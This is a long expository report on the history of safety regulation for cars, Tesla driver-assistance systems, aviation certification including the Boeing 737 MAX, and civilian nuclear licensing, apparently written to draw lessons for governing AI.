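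The effects of measures against drink-driving are easier to separate from those of car design. The share of traffic deaths involving an impaired driver fell from more than 40 per cent in 1984 to 31 per cent in 2012. If the share had stayed at 40 per cent and other deaths had been the same, total deaths in 2012 would have been about 15 per cent higher. This rough estimate combines the effects of stricter laws, the higher drinking age, policing and a change in attitudes that Norton places in a later period of "responsibility". The gain from rules on conduct was substantial, though smaller than the gain from safer vehicles and seat belts.

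The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known challenge to all this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He accepted that the new equipment protected people in a crash, but argued that drivers who feel safer take more risks. He fitted a statistical model to death rates for 1947–65, with factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the number of young drivers, and used it to predict the rates for 1966–72. Engineering studies implied that regulation should have kept deaths well below the prediction, but Peltzman found no such gap. Fewer occupants seemed to be dying, but more pedestrians were, as one would expect if drivers had become more reckless.

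Critics replied that Peltzman's result depended on how he set up the model. Leon Robertson (1977) objected that the death counts mixed cars with trucks and motorcycles, which the standards did not cover. John Graham and Steven Garber (1984) showed that equally reasonable versions of the equation implied that regulation had saved thousands of lives. Kahane's later figures suggest a simpler problem, because they imply that safety equipment had reduced risk by less than 10 per cent even by 1975. The effect by 1972 would then have been small enough for ordinary forecasting errors to hide it.

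Many of Kahane's underlying studies measure survival once a crash has happened, so they can't fully rule out that safer cars lead to more crashes. Other evidence makes it unlikely that riskier driving cancelled the whole benefit. If it had done so after 1983, the index for everything else should have risen steeply, but it fell. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared states as their belt laws took effect and found that greater belt use reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA had been assuming, with no significant sign of more careless driving. Safer vehicles have almost certainly saved a very large number of lives, but the figure of 613,501 does not measure the effect of the 1966 Act.

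### Autopilot and foreseeable misuse

Driver assistance makes it even harder to separate the driver from the car. Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. It is a "Level 2" system, meaning that the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises at all times. No federal standard specifies how such a system must keep the driver's attention, so NHTSA has had to rely on its power over defects.

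NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after a Model S hit a lorry crossing its path in May 2016. It closed the case without identifying a defect trend, and noted that Tesla had begun disabling Autopilot for the rest of the drive when drivers ignored warnings. A second investigation reached a different result. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, mostly because data were lacking, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver had time to respond to. In at least 13 fatal crashes, "foreseeable driver misuse" seemed to play a part.

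The supporting analysis, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), gives the reasons. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this. In a set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet drivers in these crashes had passed Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention. NHTSA also objected that the steering resisted drivers' inputs and switched off when they corrected it, whereas the rival systems the agency tested resumed on their own. It thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

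These figures do not show that cars on Autopilot crash more often than other cars. The sample consists of crashes, so it leaves out every occasion when a driver looked up in time. Tesla's own data could not supply a rate, because the company mostly learned of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA's argument was narrower and doesn't need a rate: the design made inattention likely, the maker could have expected it, and other makers had found ways to discourage it. The driver was misusing the car, and the regulator still treated the design as defective. (In 2025 a Florida jury also held Tesla partly liable for an Autopilot death.)

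Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer which features were on. Because the remedy was software, almost every owner received it, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 cars remedied, or 98.8 per cent. This removes one traditional weakness of recalls, but the remedy itself may still be inadequate. In April 2024, after 20 further crashes, the agency began examining whether it worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

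Attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that still requires supervision. NHTSA had been investigating how FSD performs in glare, dust and other poor visibility, and in March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect that poor visibility was impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

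Some inquiries end in the company's favor. In April 2026 NHTSA ended its investigation of a feature for moving a Tesla remotely, because the incidents were infrequent and minor and Tesla had updated the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The agency also rejected a petition to recall 2.26 million Teslas over unintended acceleration, CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* reports.

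Much of what regulators know about driver-assistance systems comes from a standing order that makes manufacturers report certain crashes, including fatal ones in which the system was on within 30 seconds of impact, but the public sees less of this information. In August 2026 a Tesla Model Y crossed the median of a New Jersey road and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a heavily redacted federal filing where Tesla had marked the system "Verified Engaged". In November Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more such matches. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it did.

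As cars take over more of the driving, traffic offences start to look like product defects. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency was reviewing 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A year later it took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in school zones. The allegation, described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), rests largely on video clips and may lead to no action. A speed limit is the standard example of a use rule, but a car with no driver has nobody aboard for the police to fine, so if the petitioner is right, the remedy would be a recall.

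## How did aviation come to certify aircraft, airlines and pilots separately?

An American carmaker certifies its own cars, but an aircraft manufacturer can't deliver a new kind of airliner until the government has approved the design, the factory and the individual aircraft. The airline that buys it and the pilots who fly it also need their own certificates. Congress built most of this system between 1926 and 1958, and much of the industry wanted it.

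For more than two decades after the Wright brothers' first flights in 1903, the United States had no federal rules on civil flying. Barnstormers, pilots who performed stunts at county fairs, had 179 accidents with 85 deaths in 1923, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*. The barnstormers opposed federal licensing because it threatened their livelihood. Manufacturers lobbied for it, since people who associated flying with death would not buy airline tickets.

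Congress passed the *Air Commerce Act* (1926) at the urging of industry leaders, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's history of its own origins (FAA, 2012). No single crash led to it. The Act made the secretary of commerce responsible for fostering aviation as well as regulating it.

The first regulations, issued on the last day of 1926, required separate licences for aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce and for their pilots and mechanics. The department approved its first design, a three-seat biplane called the Buhl Airster, in March 1927. Eight days later William MacCracken, who ran the new system, received the first federal pilot's licence. Orville Wright had turned it down because he no longer flew and didn't think he needed it to confirm his place in history, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*.

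### What the crashes of 1935 and 1956 changed

In May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the political uproar that followed led to the creation of an independent Air Safety Board, which Congress set up in the *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* (1938). But most of the Act had other origins. The reference entry *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)* traces it to charges of collusion over airmail contracts and to disputes among the three federal bodies that shared control of the airlines. A federal commission had already recommended a single regulator in January 1935, and rival bills then made little progress until 1938, as Time's *Transport* (1938) recounts.

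The 1938 Act covered fares and routes as well as safety, and it wrote into law the separate certificates for designs, factories, individual aircraft, airlines and pilots that the FAA still issues. The Air Safety Board lasted only two years. In 1940 President Roosevelt reorganised the system and gave accident investigation to a new Civil Aeronautics Board. The new board also wrote the safety rules, according to the Library of Congress (2022), so investigators who found a rule at fault would be criticising their own agency.

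In February 1956 President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan the future of air traffic control. On 30 June two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. In August 1957 Congress asked for a plan for an independent aviation agency by January 1959, and the FAA was created in 1958. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the accident "a major factor" in the agency's creation, but it seems to have played a smaller role, since Eisenhower had appointed Curtis before it happened.

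Two more collisions, both between airliners and military jets, killed 61 people in April and May 1958. The day after the second, the chairmen of two congressional panels introduced bills for the new agency, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*. In his *Special Message to the Congress*, Eisenhower (1958) said he had meant to send his proposal early in the next session, but the latest collision had made the need too urgent to wait. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August. The Grand Canyon disaster had strengthened the case for a reform already under way, and the 1958 collisions brought it forward by some months.

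The longer-term cause was traffic. The FAA (2022) counts 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955. Apart from radar around major airports, controllers still used much the same system their predecessors had devised for airliners cruising at 160 miles an hour. The 1958 Act put civil and military traffic under one authority, but modernising the equipment took longer, and in December 1960 two airliners collided over New York, killing 134 people, including six on the ground.

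### From the drawing board to a scheduled flight

An airliner now passes through six layers of control before it carries a paying passenger.

| Layer | What it covers | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | Product rule |
| Production certificate | The factory and its quality control | Development rule |
| Airworthiness certificate | Each finished aircraft | Product rule |
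| Airline certificate | The airline's training, maintenance, manuals and management | Operator rule |
| Pilot's licence | Skill, experience and health, with a separate rating for each type of large jet | Operator rule |
| Air traffic rules | Routes, heights and distances between aircraft | Use rule |

The type certificate takes the longest. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which standards apply. These range from the strength of the wings to cockpit doors that resist forced entry, a requirement added after the attacks of September 2001. The manufacturer must then show that its design meets them. Under long-standing FAA guidance, no single fault may cause a failure that would destroy an airliner, and such a failure must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours.

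Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the reliability of the parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. A design that relies on one such sensor falls short of the standard of one failure in a billion hours by a factor of 10,000. Two such sensors would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, but only if their failures are independent.

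Much of the work of certifying an aircraft is done on paper, as Boeing's 737 MAX 10 shows. The FAA approved it on 20 October 2026. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, but when the last certification flight landed in July, only 32 per cent of the system safety assessments were complete, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026).

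When the FAA issued the type certificate, it also updated the list of models Boeing may build under its production certificate. Each MAX 10 then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Before putting the new model into service, an airline must show the FAA that it can maintain it and train crews for it.

Nobody needs federal permission to design an aircraft, build a prototype or test it in a wind tunnel. The manufacturer does need an experimental certificate to fly the prototype. This certificate allows test flights without a type certificate, but it forbids carrying paying passengers and normally restricts early flights to areas over water or thinly populated land. Flights that count towards approval need a further clearance. The Boeing 737 MAX 10, for example, needed the FAA's agreement to enter its second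 phase of testing, according to Aviation News' *Boeing 737 MAX 10 Advances to Next FAA Flight-Test Phase* (2026).

Manufacturers have less freedom in how they develop software, because no test programme can cover every state a complex program might enter. The FAA therefore examines how the manufacturer wrote the program as well as how it performs. The usual standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) stresses that the standard requires documentation throughout the software's life, so that auditors can trace each requirement to the code and the tests. A firm that starts keeping these records only after the software is finished will struggle to get approval, so in practice the rule on the finished product also regulates development.

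### Learning from accidents and near misses

Federal investigators at first kept their findings secret, Johnson notes in a history of the 1931 crash that killed Knute Rockne, a celebrated football coach. Public grief over Rockne forced the Commerce Department to start publishing accident reports. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened in 1967 and became fully independent of the transport department in 1975. It decides the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't write rules. Witnesses have somewhat less to fear from being frank because the NTSB can't punish anyone and litigants can't use its report as evidence in a damages suit.

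When a crash reveals a fault, the FAA can issue an order covering every aircraft that has it. A crash can also lead to changes in other countries. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 because ice had blocked its speed sensors and the pilots then mishandled a stall. Afterward, Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330s and A340s, and regulators made airline pilots around the world train for stalls at high altitude.

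Accident investigations begin only after an accident, so the industry also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names. A person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoids an FAA penalty, although accidents and crimes are not covered.

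Since 1997, airlines, unions and government agencies have also analysed risks together in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members agreed not to compete on safety. Airlines now examine recordings from ordinary flights, which can show, for example, that approaches to a certain runway are becoming too fast before anyone crashes there. Higgins argues in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that AI companies should set up something similar.

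Collecting data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. The 1958 Act was supposed to prevent such collisions. The NTSB found that in a little over three years before the accident, helicopters and airliners had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport more than 15,000 times.

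### How much safer has flying become?

Issues in Science and Technology gives a rate of 100 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in the late 1920s, 10 in the 1930s, one in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. These are round numbers, and the earliest may mix stunt flying with airline flights, but the fall in the rate is very large even if the figures are badly off.

The article's own figures contradict its claim that flying is now another 1,000 times safer than in the 1970s. It calculates that the 1920s rate would produce 20 airliner crashes a day at present traffic levels, which implies about 20 million miles a day, or 110 billion over 15 years. It reports that passengers died on US airlines in five of the last 15 years. At least five fatal accidents in 110 billion miles is at most about 22 times better than the 1970s rate. Before the Washington collision, Higgins put the risk of dying as a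 passenger on a US airline below one in 98 million.

It is much harder to say what caused the improvement. The tenfold fall after the 1926 Act coincided with sturdier metal aircraft and better instruments, and with lit airways and radio beacons that the government built under the same Act. Jet engines later proved far more reliable than piston engines. Issues in Science and Technology gives most of the credit to the way the industry learns from each accident, and Higgins to the shift from investigating crashes to predicting them. By the Safety Team's own count, the risk of death on US airlines fell by 83 per cent in the decade to 2008, which gives Higgins some support. But airlines were also installing better collision and terrain warnings in those years, some of which Congress or the FAA required. There is no comparable century without certificates to measure against, and these figures don't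 separate the effects of each change as Kahane's do for cars.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. It was a variant of an airliner that the FAA had first approved in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amended type certificate. Unchanged parts of the design generally had to meet only older standards. The FAA issued the amended certificate in March 2017. Within two years of the model entering service, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

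The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too readily in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

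MCAS was originally designed to also need a second signal, from a sensor that measured g-forces, and could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot corrected the movement and the remaining sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS would move the stabilizer again.

Boeing could rely on one sensor because it rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category in which the FAA tolerates a failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it quickly, and federal guidelines allowed four seconds for this. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to, according to the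 House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote that report, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing wanted airlines to move crews from older 737s to the MAX without paying for simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, partly to limit the extra certification and training it would otherwise require. References to MCAS were later removed from the pilots' manual.

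On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX set off MCAS on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what was wrong and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer motor. The captain did not mention this in the log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

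The FAA responded by reminding pilots of the procedure for an uncontrolled stabilizer. That December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people aboard died. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

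As with Tesla's Autopilot, the MAX's design depended on a human response that the manufacturer had reason to doubt. Some commentators blamed the airlines. Lion Air's maintenance was poor, and the mechanic who replaced the sensor supplied photographs of a different aircraft as proof of the repair. The Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and even a better-prepared crew would have faced a system that nobody had properly explained to them.

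### Delegation before and after the crashes

The FAA has never had enough staff to check everything itself, and it has relied on private delegates since 1927, when it appointed doctors to examine pilots. Under the current programme, a unit inside Boeing checks the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The unit's staff depend on Boeing for their salaries, but the arrangement differs from the self-certification of cars because they exercise the FAA's authority, which the agency can withdraw.

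The House investigators found that this conflict mattered. One of the delegates raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them to the FAA. In other cases, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. In an internal survey, 43 per cent of the FAA safety staff who responded thought that the agency delegated too much. But an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the delegation system in January 2020, and accident rates had fallen for decades while it was in use.

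Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX had complied with the rules. The investigators took this as proof that the rules needed fixing, and the MAX shows that approval is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. It is weaker evidence against requiring approval, because Boeing would have had even less reason to test its assumptions if it could have certified the design alone.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, clearly in response to the accidents. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, such as how a system like MCAS behaves. The FAA approves the individual delegates, and it can't delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Manufacturers must also run a company-wide system for finding and managing hazards, aviation's closest equivalent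 to the company rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for AI.

The FAA took a more direct part in the next approvals. It certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after nearly ten years. The FAA (2026) reports that it carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' responses. It also required a redesigned engine anti-icing system because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet.

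Boeing also had the right to issue airworthiness certificates, which cover the quality of each finished aircraft. The FAA withdrew this right for the MAX in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022 after production faults. Government inspectors were therefore signing the certificates when Boeing delivered a MAX to Alaska Airlines in 2023 without the bolts meant to hold a panel in place. The panel blew out in flight in January 2024. Nobody died, but the government's final check had not caught a fault hidden behind the cabin wall. The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 a month and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

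From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, which in effect tested whether the company's checks were as strict as the government's. The FAA (2026) found comparable results and returned the job to Boeing for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. But comparable results could mean that both sides were missing the same faults. The agency's better argument is that its inspectors can now spend more time on the factory floor, where they might notice a fault such as a missing bolt before a panel hides it.

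Ryan describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, but Congress had relaxed one of them. The Act barred the approval of new airliners after December 2022 unless they had an alerting system that ranks warnings so that pilots know which to deal with first. Boeing missed the deadline with the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and Congress exempted both on the condition that every MAX have a way to deal with false angle readings and a means for pilots to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings. Newly built aircraft must have these from October 2027, and those already flying must have them by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

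## Why was civilian nuclear power licensed from the start?

American companies have never been free to build a nuclear reactor without federal permission, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can design and build a prototype before it needs a federal certificate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a virtual government monopoly under a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and left no room for private commercial use. Congress passed it a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, mainly to keep military secrets and continue making weapons. There were no civilian reactors yet, so the law was not a response to a civilian reactor accident.

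Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, also trace the next step, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, to the Cold War. By the early 1950s American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would gain prestige and allies by building power reactors first. The Act therefore let private companies own and run reactors, but only under an AEC licence, and the government kept ownership of the fuel. Licensing relaxed earlier restrictions by letting companies into a field that Congress had closed, whereas Congress's steamboat rules had restricted an existing industry.

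Congress did not open the field completely, partly because reactors and bombs depend on the same physics and some reactor materials can be diverted to weapons. The materials are also hazardous before any customer uses them. Too much enriched uranium or plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction, and a reactor accumulates intensely radioactive by-products as soon as it runs at power, even in a test. A rule that applied only once a utility began selling electricity would not have protected people near such a test.

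Nuclear power is therefore the clearest exception to Perault's claim about history, but its relevance to AI is disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and owes much of its development to private actors. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, warns against simple analogies and notes the common objection that states controlled most risky nuclear technology in the 1950s. This difference matters for licensing because a law requiring a licence to train AI models would restrict something companies already do, whereas no American company had a reactor business to lose in 1954.

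### A permit to build, a licence to run

The 1954 Act set out two steps. A utility first applied for a construction permit, describing the site, the planned design and its safety features. AEC staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the application. The commissioners could approve it if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk. Once the utility had built the plant, the AEC checked it again before issuing an operating licence, which allowed the utility to load fuel. The people at the controls also needed licences.

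The construction permit is a development rule in the strict sense, but the AEC did not require a finished design before granting one. Reactor technology was too new for general standards, so the agency judged each case separately and deferred unresolved questions to the second licensing step. It also had a duty to promote the industry it regulated. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would end nuclear power just as it was starting.

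The risk in this arrangement became obvious in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's expert committee reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. The agency's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, while the application was still under review. The commissioners granted the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Years later, a fault disrupted the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, stress that no radiation escaped and that the incident did not seriously test the reactor's layers of protection. That is to the design's credit, but the AEC had still approved construction before anyone could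 be sure the reactor would run safely there.

Congress responded in 1957, well before the fuel melted. It made the expert committee a statutory body, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required public hearings. In 1974 it split the AEC and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The 1957 reforms were part of the Price-Anderson Act, whose main purpose was to limit liability. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than any other American industry could get, but companies still thought this too little. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress acted. The Act added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at the combined $560 million. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure "rather arbitrarily" to avoid giving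 the industry unlimited cover.

The cap created a version of the judgment-proof problem, because liability gave an owner no reason to count harm above the limit. An AEC study published the same year, known as WASH-740, estimated property damage in its worst case at up to $7 billion. A precaution that reduced the chance of such an accident by one in 10,000 would prevent $700,000 of expected damage but reduce expected capped liability by only $56,000, most of which the Treasury would have borne. Owners still had some reason to be careful, because they could lose an expensive plant. But Congress had deliberately weakened liability for the largest accidents, so preventing them depended more on licensing.

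In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share of accident cover with a pool that all reactor owners must pay into after a serious accident at any plant, so each owner has a financial stake in how safely the others run their plants. The total cover is now about $16 billion.

### Three Mile Island

The worst accident at an American commercial reactor began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it was meant to, but then it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, so the operators believed it was shut while cooling water poured out through it.

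Emergency pumps started automatically, but a misleading gauge made it look as if there was too much water in the system. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling it, so they cut the emergency flow to a trickle. Nobody closed a backup valve for more than two hours, and about half the core eventually melted.

The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. About 144,000 people nonetheless left the area, many of them after the NRC's chairman began to worry that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. There was too little oxygen for it to do so.

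President Carter appointed a commission on the Three Mile Island accident under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse, and it found failures well beyond the crew on duty. In September 1977 a valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The commission found that the companies had failed to act on safety information like this and that the NRC had a similar problem. As with the United crew's near miss in 1974, the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

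Training was poor too. In recollections reprinted by MIT Technology Review, Kemeny described a manufacturer's head of training who was proud of having banned engineers from teaching operators because nobody could understand them. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors, notes that the regulator, the NRC, had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but considered most of them unimportant.

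Until 1979 the NRC had tried to regulate "power plants not people", Longstreth and colleagues write. It then made operator training, examinations and licensing stricter, promoted the use of simulators, and had utilities review their control rooms for confusing layouts and displays. It stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant site and set up an office to study faults across the industry. Utilities also had to plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles. Nuclear regulation thus turned from the machine to the people running it, the reverse of American car safety law, which had started with drivers and later turned to vehicles.

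### The industry inspects itself

Utilities feared that another accident anywhere would put them all out of business. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. It grades the plants, shares lessons from faults and accredits training programmes. INPO keeps its grades confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare with the rest, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

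Peer pressure did not always work. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. The case suggests that INPO's criticism was most effective when the government could close a plant.

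The operation of American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. INPO's president, James Ellis, told the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and by then typically had none. Automatic shutdowns protect the reactor, but frequent ones indicate equipment faults or mistakes and put a plant under stress. American reactors produced just over 60 per cent of their maximum possible output in the 1980s, compared with 74 per cent in Germany. By 2000 the American figure had begun to exceed 90 per cent.

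We can't easily tell how much of this to credit to INPO, the NRC or the utilities, because all three changed after 1979 and no plants stayed outside the system for comparison. Profit also mattered. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that operating performance rose by about 10 per cent as electricity markets opened to competition and companies consolidated ownership of reactors. Meltdowns are also so rare that the absence of another in the United States doesn't prove much.

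Some of the new oversight also seems to have been badly aimed. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a study that utilities commissioned in 1994, 41 per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not going along with NRC requests. The utilities had an interest in that finding, but the NRC's own inspector general agreed that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on what mattered for safety. By contrast, Congress's auditors complained in 1997 that the NRC was tolerating declining performance at some plants. After a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third, the agency adopted a system in 2000 that grades problems by how much they affect safety. The industry praised it, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC.

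### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test for which operators had disabled safety systems. The reactor had no American-style containment building. So much radiation escaped that iodine-131 levels near Three Mile Island were three times as high as after that plant's own accident. Walker and Wellock stress the operators' blunders, but in 1992 an international expert group put much more weight on the reactor's design, which meant that inserting the control rods could briefly increase power.

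The Soviet authorities modified their other reactors of this type, and governments agreed on treaties covering early notification of accidents and, in 1994, basic safety duties. The accident had little effect on American design rules but more on American politics. Massachusetts refused to help plan evacuations for the Seabrook plant, just across its border in New Hampshire, and in 1988 the NRC decided that it could evaluate a utility's own plan when state or local officials would not take part.

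At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and a tsunami then flooded the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the plant's operator, the government and the regulator. Japan moved regulation out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as Congress had done in 1974, and made existing plants meet tougher standards before restarting. The NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators for use when all normal power fails. It also ordered older boiling-water reactors to improve their vents. In 2019 its commissioners voted three to two against a broader requirement to protect the portable equipment from newly estimated floods and earthquakes.

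### Did regulation make reactors unaffordable?

The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, licensed in 1960, cost about $39 million, or $220 per kilowatt of capacity. Seabrook, licensed in 1990, cost more than $6 billion, or over $5,200 per kilowatt. The cost per kilowatt rose 23-fold, or about fivefold after adjusting for general inflation.

Much of the industry's cost increase came before the Three Mile Island accident. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors built worldwide. American reactors started around 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Those started in the early 1970s and finished before the accident cost about $1,800 to $2,500, and some of those still under construction in 1979 eventually cost around $11,000. But costs rose much less in several other countries, and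 in South Korea they fell by about half over the decades. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

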